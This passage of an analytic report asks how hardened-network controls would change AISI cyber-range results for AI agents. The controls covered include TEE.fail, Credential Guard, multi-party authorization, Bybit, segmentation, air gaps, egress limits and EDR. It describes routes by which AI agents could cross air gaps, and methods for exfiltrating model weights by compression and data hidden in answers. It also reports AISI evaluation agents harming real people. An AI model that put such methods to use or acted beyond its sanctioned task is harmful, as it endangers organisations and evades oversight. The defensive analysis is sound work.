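Confidential computing has also failed against people who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of recent Intel and AMD servers, the protected areas in which programs run. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the traffic between them. The processors encrypt this traffic deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the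 same encrypted value. By recognizing repeated values, the researchers could work out secret keys, including keys that sign attestation reports.

TEE.fail followed WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks on an older type of memory. WireTap came from much the same group as TEE.fail. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, which used a device that cost about $50. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their products are meant to withstand.

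An AI model that works only over a network can't install a device in a server. These attacks still matter to organizations that trust their data center's staff and physical security, because an attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key, and forge reports that a distant customer will accept. If the customer accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker never has to enter the customer's data center. The customer is safer if it accepts only reports from particular machines in known locations.

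We can't infer much about AI ability from this, because AISI's three ranges didn't test physical attacks. An organization that relies on confidential computing should judge the physical security of its servers separately from range results.

### Credential Guard on ordinary machines

Windows keeps login secrets in memory so that employees don't have to retype their passwords for every file server. These secrets include the NT hash and the ticket-granting ticket of Kerberos, the main login protocol in Windows networks. A user needs the ticket-granting ticket to get tickets for individual services. An attacker with administrator rights on a machine could traditionally read these secrets and use them elsewhere. If a technician had signed in to a salesman's laptop, the attacker would get the technician's access too.

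Credential Guard is meant to prevent this. It relies on virtualization-based security, in which a hypervisor (the software layer that runs virtual machines) sets aside memory that the rest of Windows can't read. An isolated process in that memory holds the secrets. When Windows has to prove the user's identity, the ordinary login process sends a request to the isolated one, which does the calculation and returns only the result, as StarWind's *What is Credential Guard* explains. Microsoft allows only a small set of signed programs in the isolated process, and no device drivers.

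While a Windows machine is running, the hypervisor provides most of the protection for login secrets. The TPM protects the master key for data that has to survive a restart, but Windows normally discards login secrets at shutdown and refreshes them at the next sign-in, so the TPM contributes less than the phrase "hardware root of trust" suggests.

Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview* claims that malware with administrator privileges can't extract the secrets it isolates. Microsoft also lists several limits:

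- Malware on the machine can still use the privileges of any account signed in there.
- A keylogger can record a password as somebody types it.
- The isolation doesn't cover local accounts or programs that manage their own credentials.
- It protects the ticket-granting ticket but not the tickets for individual services.

In *Analysis of the Attack Surface of Windows 10 Virtualization-Based Security* (2016), Wojtczuk added that virtualization-based security does nothing to stop an attacker from stealing documents or accessing the company network. At the pump manufacturer, an attacker on a designer's computer could open the drawings without stealing any password hashes.

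Even the core protection isn't perfect. SpecterOps' *Catching Credential Guard Off Guard* (2025) reported new ways to extract credentials from fully patched Windows systems with modern protections switched on.

Starting with Windows 11 version 22H2 and Windows Server 2025, Windows turns on Credential Guard by default on machines that meet Microsoft's requirements. Many machines still run without it, because Microsoft's licenses cover the Enterprise and Education editions but not Pro, and because an update doesn't reverse an administrator's earlier decision to turn it off. The default setting also lacks the firmware lock that stops an attacker from disabling Credential Guard by changing the Windows registry.

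Some companies have reasons to leave Credential Guard off. It blocks several older login methods, so programs that need them stop working. Redmond Magazine's *Why Modern Windows Credential Security Requires a New Defender Mindset* (2026) also warns that clearing the TPM can make some stored credentials permanently unrecoverable. Anyone who wants to discount a test because it lacked Credential Guard should therefore first check that the target has it running.

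### Whether its absence mattered in Zero Energy

AISI turned off virtualization-based security because it worked poorly inside the range's virtual machines, but that isn't a permanent obstacle. Microsoft supports Credential Guard in newer virtual machines on its Hyper-V hypervisor if the host has suitable hardware.

The objective, the research Administrator's NT hash, is the kind of secret that Credential Guard protects, so it is tempting to conclude that the missing control guarded the objective itself. But the protection depends on where the hash is:

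| Where an attacker might find the hash | Would Credential Guard have protected it? |
|---|---|
| The account database on a domain controller | No |
| The memory of a domain controller | No useful protection |
| The memory of an ordinary machine where the Administrator had signed in | Yes, in most cases |
| Calculated from a password recorded by a keylogger | No |

The account database always contains the hash, because domain controllers need it to check logins. Microsoft says that Credential Guard doesn't protect this database and adds no security to domain controllers, and recommends against enabling it there. *Why you should not enable Credential Guard on Domain Controllers*, an older Microsoft post, explains that anyone who can read the login process's memory on a domain controller already has domain administrator rights, so hiding the secrets there doesn't help.

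If the models took the hash from a domain controller, the missing control would not have applied to the last step of the attack path. A domain controller is the more likely source, because Zero Energy had no real users and a well-run network rarely has its built-in Administrator signed in on ordinary machines.

The missing control, Credential Guard, might have obstructed an earlier step. The models needed powerful rights before they could read the database, and one common way to get them is to take another administrator's credentials from the memory of an ordinary machine, which Credential Guard makes harder. Another way is to attack the domain controller's services over the network. Credential Guard doesn't protect against that, and the router error let the models reach the domain controllers directly from their Kali machine.

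Press accounts of the test don't describe the attack route step by step. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that the models experimented and built tools "to attack the hardened services". This fits a direct attack on network services better than collecting passwords from memory, though the models may have done both.

Turning off virtualization-based security may also have weakened the domain controllers in a way unrelated to Credential Guard, because memory integrity depends on it. Memory integrity keeps unapproved code out of the core of Windows, and organizations can use it on servers. If a model's attack involved running such code on a domain controller, memory integrity would have made the attack harder.

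On balance, the absence of Credential Guard is a weak reason to discount the Zero Energy result. Readers can check the technical report for any step in which a model took a credential from the memory of a machine that wasn't a domain controller. Without such a step, the discount for Credential Guard should be zero. If there is one, and the model had no other way forward, the discount could be large, because every run faced the same network.

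### How multi-party authorization works

Google's engineers described multi-party authorization in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a book they published in 2020. A typical system handles a sensitive action in four steps:

1. Request. An engineer who wants to copy a confidential file states which file, for what reason and for how long.
2. Independent review. A colleague with the right to approve checks the request against what they know about the work.
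3. Enforcement. The system that controls the file looks for a valid approval of this exact action, and refuses without one even if the request comes from an administrator.
4. Expiry. The permission ends after a set time, and a record of the request and the approval remains.

The third step makes the rule a technical control rather than just a company policy. An attacker with an administrator's account can ignore a rule that exists only in the staff handbook.

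Anthropic is one AI company that has documented its use of multi-party authorization. In its 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, it recommended a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems and staff ask a coworker for time-limited access, giving a business reason. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models, and listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. It designed these controls mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. This is Anthropic's own description, and it includes no figures for how often approvers refuse requests.

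Multi-party authorization needs to cover code as well as data, because an attacker who can't get approval to read the weights might change a program that already has permission to read them. Google therefore has a system that checks, before a program runs on its production machines, whether someone other than the author reviewed the code.

Most organizations keep an override so that engineers can repair the approval system if it fails. Google calls this a breakglass mechanism. A poorly guarded override lets an attacker do alone what normally takes two people. Google's engineers advise restricting it to a few people, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. For some systems, they recommend allowing it only from particular physical locations.

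The book also warns about approvers whose computers are all under the same central management. An attacker who can compromise one of those computers can probably compromise several, and then supply both the request and the approval. One remedy is to have people approve from a separate, better-protected device, such as a dedicated phone.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. Payments from the wallet that held the money required approval from several people, each using a signing key stored in a hardware device. Bybit therefore had both of the controls in this section, and the thieves took the money without copying a key or forging an approval.

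The attackers targeted a website belonging to another company, Safe, where the signers prepared their transactions. According to the investigation that Safe published with the security company Mandiant, the attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February and used stolen session tokens to get into Safe's cloud account. They then changed the website's code so that it would behave differently for Bybit.

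The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, because that is what the website displayed. But the data sent to their hardware devices was an instruction giving the thieves control of the wallet. The devices showed the data in a form that is hard to interpret, so the signers approved it. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, gave the last signature.

Requiring several signatures makes mistakes much rarer when the signers' mistakes are unrelated. If two signers each miss a false request one time in ten, both will then miss it one time in a hundred. At Bybit the mistakes were closely related because all the signers relied on the same falsified website, so adding more signers who looked at it would hardly have helped. One signer with a separate device that translated the instruction into plain language could have stopped the theft.

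The case also shows why a system that relies on hardware keys needs to protect both account access and signing. The attackers used the session tokens to enter Safe's cloud account without a new login, and the signing devices signed what they received.

### Why a range without people can't test it

Suppose AISI had put multi-party authorization into Zero Energy, so that reading the research files required a second person's approval. A range without staff has no second person. The designers would have to choose how the system responds to a request:

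- If it refuses every request, the model faces an obstacle that no real company could work with, and failure shows little about a real approver.
- If it approves every request, the control is there in name only.
- If a script approves requests that contain a plausible reason and a valid project number, the test measures whether the model can satisfy the script.

A real approver's decision depends on things that a range lacks. A colleague may know that the engineer is on holiday or that the project ended in March, but may also have approved forty requests that week and stopped reading them. An attacker who has read the staff's mail for a month can write a much more convincing request than one who arrived an hour ago. Testers could use another AI model as the approver to give the attacker something to persuade, but they would need to compare the results with those from human approvers before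 applying them to a company.

A cyber range can test whether the approval requirement is enforced. Its designers could give the model an administrator's account and see whether it can reach the files without approval, for instance by changing the software that enforces the requirement, creating a fake approver or using the emergency override. For many organizations this may be the more informative test, because an attacker who can switch off the requirement doesn't have to convince anyone to approve the request.

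The result in Zero Energy suggests checking whether the approval system depends on the Windows domain. A domain administrator can normally change the software and accounts on the domain's machines. If the approval system runs on those machines and takes its list of approvers from the domain, an attacker with the Administrator's hash could probably approve their own requests. Control of the domain isn't enough to approve a request if the system has separate administrators and uses keys in an HSM that releases a signature only when two people present their own devices.

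### When the controls block an attack

Whether a control blocks an attack depends largely on whether the attacker needs to obtain a secret or only to have it used once. The table applies this distinction to some possible objectives in a test or a real attack.

| What the attacker wants | Control at the target | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| To log in from their own computer after phishing an employee | Security key | Blocks it, unless account recovery is weaker than the login |
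| To use systems on which an employee is already signed in | Security key | Little effect while the session lasts |
| To forge signatures for years | HSM | Blocks it, barring a flaw in the device or algorithm |
| To get one malicious update signed | HSM alone | The attacker has to control a machine that may request signatures |
| To reuse a technician's hash from a salesman's laptop | Credential Guard | Blocks the usual method; the attacker may wait for a typed password |
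| To read the account database on a domain controller | Credential Guard | None |
| To read a protected program's memory from the cloud host | Confidential computing | Blocks it for remote intruders, barring flaws in the processor or program |
| To copy confidential files with one administrator's account | Multi-party authorization | The attacker has to mislead an approver, disable enforcement or use the override |

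A control that changes the attacker's task without blocking it can still help the defender a lot. An attacker who has to work through the salesman's laptop can act only while it is switched on and connected. An attacker who needs an approval has to send a request to a colleague, who may ask the engineer about it. But these delays and traces reduce the attacker's chances only if somebody notices them in time, so a company that has hardware keys and no monitoring should not count on the full benefit.

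A reader with a test result can go through the model's route and mark each step where it copied a secret or acted with a single account. A target with hardware-protected keys and multi-party authorization would have forced a different method at those steps. If the model only used a machine that already had the necessary access, hardware-protected keys would have changed little, and the result for that step applies to the target with almost no discount.

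## Segmented networks, air gaps and limits on outgoing data

Network controls determine which machines an attacker can reach and how much data they can take out. Adding these controls to a test could change the result completely or not at all, depending on which connections the attack used and how much data the attacker wanted.

### What happens to a packet

Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet carries the sender's address, the receiver's address and a port number, which identifies the service it is meant for, such as file sharing or remote login. Suppose the pump manufacturer puts its design server behind a firewall, in a segment of its own, and malware on the salesman's laptop tries to log in to it:

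1. The laptop's packet goes to the firewall, the only path between the two segments.
2. The firewall compares the addresses and the port number with a list of permitted connections.
3. If an entry matches, the firewall forwards the packet and lets the replies back.
4. If nothing matches, it drops the packet. Engineers call this default denial.

The list might have two entries, one that lets the designers' computers open drawings and one that lets the administration workstation manage the server. A stolen administrator password is then useless from the salesman's laptop. The attacker first has to take over a designer's computer or the workstation, or find a flaw in the firewall.

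A firewall that checks only addresses and ports can't distinguish a designer from an attacker who controls the designer's computer. It also relies on the sender's address, which the sending computer fills in and can falsify. A router should therefore discard any packet that arrives from outside with an inside sender's address. The router error in Zero Energy defeated this kind of check.

A one-way gateway is stricter than a firewall. It usually has a light transmitter connected by optical fiber to a receiver, with no hardware for sending anything back. A power station can use one to publish sensor readings without accepting commands from the office network. Installed in the opposite direction, the same device lets updates in and no data out, but a malicious update still gets through.

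### Subnets and enforced boundaries

A test description that mentions "several subnets" is no evidence of segmentation. A subnet is a range of network addresses, and routers pass packets freely between subnets unless someone sets rules to restrict them. Without such rules, an attacker can reach every machine, as in a flat network.

*Implementing Micro-Segmentation in a Legacy Enterprise Lab Network* compared three arrangements of a small Windows network with directory, file, web and database servers. The first had no segmentation, the second allowed only the connections that the services needed, and the third also restricted administrative connections by user identity and role. This last restriction matters because Windows file sharing and some remote administration use the same port, so a rule that lets employees open a shared folder may also let an attacker with an administrator's password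 run programs on the file server.

Many large organizations don't enforce boundaries between parts of their networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency list missing segmentation among the ten most common network misconfigurations, and CISA adds that the list reflects weaknesses even in organizations with mature defenses. SecurityBrief reports that 12% of organizations in a Zero Networks survey had direct administrative paths from users' machines to servers. Zero Networks sells segmentation products, so it has an interest in finding such paths. Even so, an organization that calls itself hardened should test its boundaries before using them as a reason to discount AI test results.

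### How shared services reconnect the parts

When part of a network has its own login system, an attacker who can reach it still needs credentials to get in. In an exercise at a US federal agency, a CISA red team took full control of one enclave but couldn't enter the Windows part of the network because it had no credentials there (CISA, 2024). The separate logins blocked that route, but the team got into the Windows network through phishing instead, then found unsecured administrator credentials that gave it access to the whole Windows domain. From there it moved into an outside organization through the trust relationships that the agency's systems had with its partners.

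Systems used for administration and maintenance often connect segments that a firewall otherwise keeps apart. If one update server installs software in both the office segment and the design segment, an attacker who controls it can install malware in both, over connections that the firewall is supposed to allow. Backup servers, monitoring software and virtual machine hosts give an attacker similar access. In Zero Energy, an attacker who controlled a tool with administrator rights in all three forests would not have needed to break into each one separately.

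A reader checking a test's segmentation should ask for a list of the permitted connections and of every account or service that can change machines in more than one segment. If the model used only connections that the target also permits, the target's segmentation is no reason to discount the result. Some discount is justified if, for example, the model went straight from an ordinary laptop to a domain controller and the target blocks that connection.

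Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the network isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to test models from both outside and inside the network. Comparing the two starting positions would show how much protection the outer boundary adds.

Segmentation can also help after defenders notice an attack. In July 2026, CISA and allied agencies published a guide on building isolation points into operational technology (Plumb, 2026, *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*). At these points, staff can cut a connection and keep the essential service running. A range with no responders doesn't measure the protection these points offer, because nobody is there to use them.

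### What an air gap takes away from an attacker

An air gap prevents an intruder from running commands immediately, seeing quickly whether they worked, or sending stolen files out over the internet, all of which an intruder on a connected network can usually do.

Slow feedback could be a particular problem for AI agents. In Zero Energy, the Astra models relied on repeated experiments, each of which depended on the result of the one before. If an attack takes 200 rounds of trying something and reading the response, an agent with a live connection might finish in a day. If a USB drive makes one round trip per working day, the same attack takes about nine months, and a mistake that crashes the malware could end it on the first day.

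An attacker who knows which software and equipment are behind the gap can avoid some of this delay by using a replica. An AI agent can run its experiments on the replica and send in only the finished program. The air gap's protection then depends mainly on how little outsiders know about what is inside.

Isolated networks still need new software, spare parts and people to run them. Staff carry files in and out, suppliers connect their laptops for maintenance, and updates arrive on removable drives. Isolation can also make a network easier to attack once somebody is in, because it is harder to keep its software up to date. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at the security company ESET, has warned that air gapping doesn't stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or poor employee habits.

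### The record of crossings

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known program to have reached an isolated network. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. It could spread through USB drives, and early infections at Iranian industrial companies suggest that suppliers carried it into the plant. Its makers couldn't rely on controlling it once it was inside, so they built in everything it needed to recognize the right equipment and act, which required detailed knowledge of the plant.

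ESET compared all 17 publicly known malware frameworks for air-gapped networks, which cover about 15 years (WeLiveSecurity, 2021). It found that all of them targeted Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET attributes them all to advanced persistent threats, meaning well-resourced groups that often work for states. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature to infect the first isolated machine or spread from it.

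Most of the frameworks were what ESET calls "connected." The attacker broke into an ordinary office computer, often by email, and the malware infected any USB drive that somebody plugged in. An employee then carried the drive across the air gap, and stolen files came back the same way. In the offline frameworks, no internet-connected computer was involved, and the evidence pointed to a person on site who prepared the drive and collected the results.

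Even after crossing the gap, attackers had little control over their malware. About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the malware inside was limited to a fixed task. Most of the others accepted just a few commands, such as stealing files that matched a pattern.

Researchers have also demonstrated many ways to send data across an air gap using physical signals from a computer, such as radio waves or sound. ESET found no confirmed case of real attackers using one. An organization with a limited budget should therefore control the use of USB drives before it pays to shield rooms against these signals.

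This record is probably incomplete. Security companies find much new malware through reports that their products send from customers' machines, but isolated machines send none. Several of the frameworks had been active for years before anyone exposed them, and ESET knew of three only from leaked documents. The 17 cases are good evidence of how attackers have crossed air gaps, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or remain undiscovered.

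GoldenJackal, an espionage group, later followed the same pattern. According to Cybersecurity Help's *GoldenJackal APT targets air-gapped systems in latest cyber espionage campaign*, the group attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 with a tool that watched for USB drives and used them to deliver programs to isolated machines. It later attacked a European government organization with a new set of tools that had separate components for collecting files, distributing commands and sending out data. ESET explains in an announcement reprinted in Version 2's *GoldenJackal APT group with air-gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) that attacking an air-gapped network takes far more resources than attacking a connected one, and that only advanced groups had so far developed frameworks for doing it.

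### Which routes an AI agent could attempt alone

AI could reduce the effort that the programming takes. In a connected framework, much of the work is breaking into an office computer and writing malware. Recent models can do at least parts of both, but they can't physically carry a drive into a building. The table breaks down the work for each route.

| Route across the gap | What an AI agent could attempt remotely | What still needs a person |
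|---|---|---|
| An employee's USB drive | Breaking into the connected computer and infecting the drive | An employee has to carry it across |
| A drive prepared by the attacker | Writing the malware | Somebody on site has to plug it in and collect any results |
| A software update | Breaking into the software maker and altering the update | Staff have to bring it in and install it |
| A supplier's laptop | Breaking into the laptop before the visit | The technician has to connect it |
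| A recruited employee | Writing messages or making calls | The employee has to agree and act |

In three of the five routes, the person helps unknowingly, so an AI agent could in principle carry out the operation without a human accomplice. But the agent would have to wait for that person to do their part in the course of their routine, and a rule that staff may use only company drives, checked at a separate scanning station, could stop the operation.

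An attacker might also send a small language model across with the malware, so the malware could adapt without outside instructions. A model small enough to run unnoticed on an office computer would be much weaker than the Astra models, and the known cases don't show how well this would work.

None of AISI's three ranges required the model to cross an air gap. The success rates on those ranges therefore apply to an isolated network only if the attacker already has a live connection inside it, for example through a forgotten modem or a technician's phone. Without such a connection, the reader needs to estimate separately the chance of crossing the gap and the chance of succeeding with little feedback.

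### Limits by destination, rate and volume

Most organizations can't disconnect their networks completely, so they restrict outgoing data. An egress limit by destination lets a machine contact only listed addresses. For example, the design server might be allowed to contact only the update server. If the list carelessly includes a public file-sharing service, attackers can evade the limit by sending data to their own account there.

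AI agents in an AISI cyber evaluation took harmful action against real people. The agents had internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. Mobile Europe reports that AISI's security team discovered the activity through unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. After the incident, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then introduced stricter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring.

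A rate limit restricts how much data can leave per second, and a volume limit restricts the total. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Even a strict-sounding rate limit of one megabit per second allows 10.8 gigabytes to leave in a day.

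In its May 2025 announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic described limits on the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are so large, stealing them requires an unusual amount of outgoing traffic, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed.

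Anthropic called these controls preliminary and gave no figure for the limit in its announcement. In the accompanying report, it says that it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that setting up the limits forced it to find out how data left its systems. Its ASL-3 protections were not intended to cover state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company. The example shows that a company can put such limits in place, but not how well they would withstand a capable intruder.

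### How long a theft takes

The minimum transfer time is the size of the data in bits divided by the rate in bits per second. One terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second the transfer takes at least 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table compares this with smaller objectives, using illustrative sizes for the drawings and the training method.

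| What the attacker takes | Size | At 1 gigabit/s | At 10 megabits/s | At 1 megabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| The pump manufacturer's drawings | 5 gigabytes | 40 seconds | 67 minutes | 11 hours |
| A written description of a training method | 100 kilobytes | Under 1 millisecond | 0.08 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| A Windows password hash | 16 bytes | Under 1 microsecond | 13 microseconds | 0.13 milliseconds |

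At a limit of 1 megabit per second, stealing the weights would take three months, which gives defenders time to notice the theft if they are looking for it. The password hash that was the objective in Zero Energy would get out in about two minutes even at one bit per second, so a target's rate limit is no reason to discount that result.

The time also depends on how much of the permitted traffic the attacker can use. A limit of 1 megabit per second is realistic at a site that sends almost nothing out, but a company that serves customers needs far more. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, by Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), assumes 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That text alone comes to about 3 terabytes a day, so an overall limit low enough to protect the weights without other defenses would cut off the customers.

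*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes two ways to tighten limits on outgoing data. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a company could compress its model's answers and set a lower limit. It could also put its most capable model behind a very strict limit and have it answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the customer. Only a few bits per answer would then have to leave the environment that holds the most valuable weights.

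### Compression and hidden channels

An attacker can also compress the weights. AI companies do this to run models more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately, while a thief can repair a damaged copy later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They cut each parameter from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 and then retrained the model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

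Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. That would cut the time to transfer a terabyte at 10 megabits per second from 9.3 days to 16 hours. Some companies already store their weights at four bits per parameter. Going from four bits to 1.15 is about a 3.5-fold reduction, so a terabyte of four-bit weights would still take 2.7 days to transfer.

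The evidence for larger models is mixed. Compressing a 7-billion-parameter model to 1.52 bits per parameter lowered its score on the same test from 70.5% to 48.5%, although Brown and colleagues retrained it much less. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but this is speculative because they based it on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't fully test the resulting model. A reasonable allowance for a 16-bit copy is compression by a factor of 10 to 20.

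Attackers can get around a speed limit on each connection by using many connections. A hundred connections at 1 megabit per second each would move a terabyte in 22 hours. If the limit applies to all traffic leaving the environment, splitting the transfer does not make it faster.

Brown and colleagues also consider an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in a model's normal answers and collects them through up to 200,000 fake customer accounts. They allow up to a tenth of each answer to carry stolen data. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. The time in days is the size after compression divided by the hidden data per day:

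T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the original size in bits, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the output per user per day in bits, N the number of fake accounts and s the share of the output that can hide data. With the highest values they allow for N and s, the formula gives these times:

| Daily output per user | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
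| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

Adding one image a day helps this attacker more than 32-fold compression does, so limits on outgoing data protect a company that offers images and audio much less than one that sells only text. Separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce the images would help. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker has already taken over the server and can read the unencrypted weights. They don't count the computation needed to compress the weights there, which might expose the attacker.

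Checking a language model's answers can limit how much data an attacker hides in them. The model picks each word partly at random, and a secret number called a seed can fix those random choices. A second, trusted computer can use the seed to check whether an answer could plausibly have come from the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that an attacker facing such a check must either risk being flagged or send hidden data below a calculable rate. The check doesn't stop an attacker from sending data through an unmonitored connection elsewhere in the data center.

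The device that enforces the limit also needs protection. If administrators can raise the limit from an ordinary workstation, an attacker who gains their access rights can do the same and then copy the weights at full speed. The physical cap in the draft SL5 standard avoids this problem.

### Small secrets and indirect theft

Rate and volume limits do little to protect customer lists, signing keys and most other targets besides the weights. Stealing a small secret can sometimes also give an attacker the weights. If a cloud provider holds a backup of them, an attacker can steal the backup's password and download the weights from there, bypassing the limited connection. An egress limit therefore has to cover every copy of the weights.

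An attacker can also try to imitate a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This involves no transfer as large as the model's weights, but Brown and colleagues note that the imitations usually perform much worse than the original.

Limits on which outside addresses a machine may contact can obstruct even a small theft, because they can block the attacker's commands as well as the stolen data. This matters for an AI agent that runs outside the target and controls an infected machine inside, since such an agent needs little bandwidth. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. At roughly four bytes per token, sending all of that text across the boundary would take an average of only 42 kilobits per second, and much of it was probably the model's own reasoning, which wouldn't have to cross.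 A limit of 1 megabit per second would hardly slow the agent down, but a rule barring the infected machine from contacting any outside address could stop it.

Zero Energy didn't test this, because the models' machine was already connected to the range. Its result therefore doesn't show how an outside attacker would keep control in a network that strictly limits where its machines can send data. Those limits would matter much less for an attacker who is already inside, such as a dishonest employee running the model on a company computer.

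## Detection, threat hunting and response

Hardware keys, segmentation and transfer limits often only slow an attacker down or make them easier to spot, so somebody still has to notice and remove the intruder before they reach their objective.

### From a log entry to an eviction

Suppose that at 2:10 on a Tuesday morning an attacker at the pump manufacturer uses the technician's stolen password to log in to the file server from the salesman's laptop, then starts a program that searches for more passwords. If the company has a SOC, the response goes roughly like this:

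1. Log. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on the file server records the login and the new program. EDR runs on each machine, records activity, raises alerts, and can block a program or cut the machine off from the network.
2. Alert. The software compares the record with its detection rules. A technician logging in to a server is normal, but a technician logging in from a salesman's laptop at night and searching for passwords matches a rule.
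3. Triage. An analyst spends a few minutes deciding whether the alert deserves more attention, for instance by checking whether the technician is on shift.
4. Investigation. The analyst works backwards to find out how the attacker got the password, and forwards to find every other machine the account has touched.
5. Eviction. Staff isolate the affected machines, disable the stolen accounts and remove anything the attacker installed. They try to do this everywhere at about the same time, because an attacker who loses one foothold and keeps another knows that the hunt is on.

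Evicting an attacker takes much longer once they control the Windows domain. Staff then have to reset the key that protects the domain's login tickets, and do it twice, because Windows also keeps the previous key.

A defense can fail at any of these stages. The file server may not record program starts, the rule may not exist, or the analyst may assume that the technician is working late. The analyst may also investigate correctly but finish an hour after the attacker has taken the drawings.

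Threat hunting starts without an alert. A hunter assumes that an intruder is already inside and has evaded the existing detection rules, then works out what traces the intruder would still leave. At the pump manufacturer, she might search six weeks of logs for administrator accounts that logged in from a machine they had never used before. Most of the results will have an innocent explanation, such as a borrowed laptop, and she investigates any that don't. Even if they are all innocent, she can turn the search into a new detection rule. Hunting depends on old records, so it finds little in a network that keeps its logs for only three days or doesn't collect them from some machines.

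### EDR that nobody acts on

Test reports and company brochures often say that a network "has EDR". This can mean that the software is installed, that somebody also reads its alerts, or that somebody acts on them in time. Only acting on the alerts in time reliably stops an attacker who keeps trying after the software blocks a first attempt.

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of SOC alert logs in which analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. The paper also cites a finding that the rules of three EDR products covered only about half of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack methods, so some attacks produce no alert.

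Prinos and Brush then tested a commercial product, Microsoft Defender XDR, which they describe as the market leader. It protected a lab of eight machines in two Active Directory forests. NodeZero, an automated attack product, attacked the lab 20 times over nine days. Between attacks, one of two language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B) chose additional protection settings. No human analyst took part.

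In the first and last attacks of each trial, Defender detected between 86% and 100% of the recorded events and prevented between 0% and 15%. The detection figure is probably too high, because most of the events seem to come from Defender's own records. NodeZero took about 120 actions per attack on average, while the event counts run from several hundred to several thousand. In NodeZero's log, the endpoint software stopped only 15 of 2,388 actions. By either measure, a company could detect an attack like these and still lose its network.

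Defender's automatic response was sometimes much more effective. In early trials it locked accounts, isolated machines and ended NodeZero's attempts so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no data. Alerts from earlier runs had accumulated and raised the machines' risk scores. Prinos and Brush therefore began clearing the alerts and releasing the isolated machines between runs. This was necessary to compare the settings fairly, but it also removed a defense that a persistent attacker would meet at a real company, where nobody clears the alerts between attempts.

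The automatic response was also hard to predict. Two attacks on the same lab with the same settings, two days apart, triggered 111 and 991 blocking actions. In the later attacks, it contained essentially only the user account NodeZero first used to get in, and not the other accounts it had stolen.

Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero and has a commercial interest in showing an attack that gets past the leading EDR product. Some test conditions also favored the attacker. The lab's virtual machines couldn't run Credential Guard, a problem AISI also had in Zero Energy, and the testers turned off Defender's cloud-based protection because Microsoft changes it continually. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of Defender's performance elsewhere. The finding that detection and prevention rates can differ so much is more likely to hold in other networks, because many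 EDR rules report activity without blocking it.

Nobody acted on the alerts in Zero Energy, so the result is weak evidence about networks where software or a person isolates a machine after repeated alerts.

### How long intruders stay undetected

Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's arrival and their discovery. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates intrusions for its customers. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations, reports that the global median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. In the executive edition, Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to a group of intruders who stay hidden for a long time, often in edge devices. These routers and gateways at a network's border typically lack the logging that ordinary computers have.

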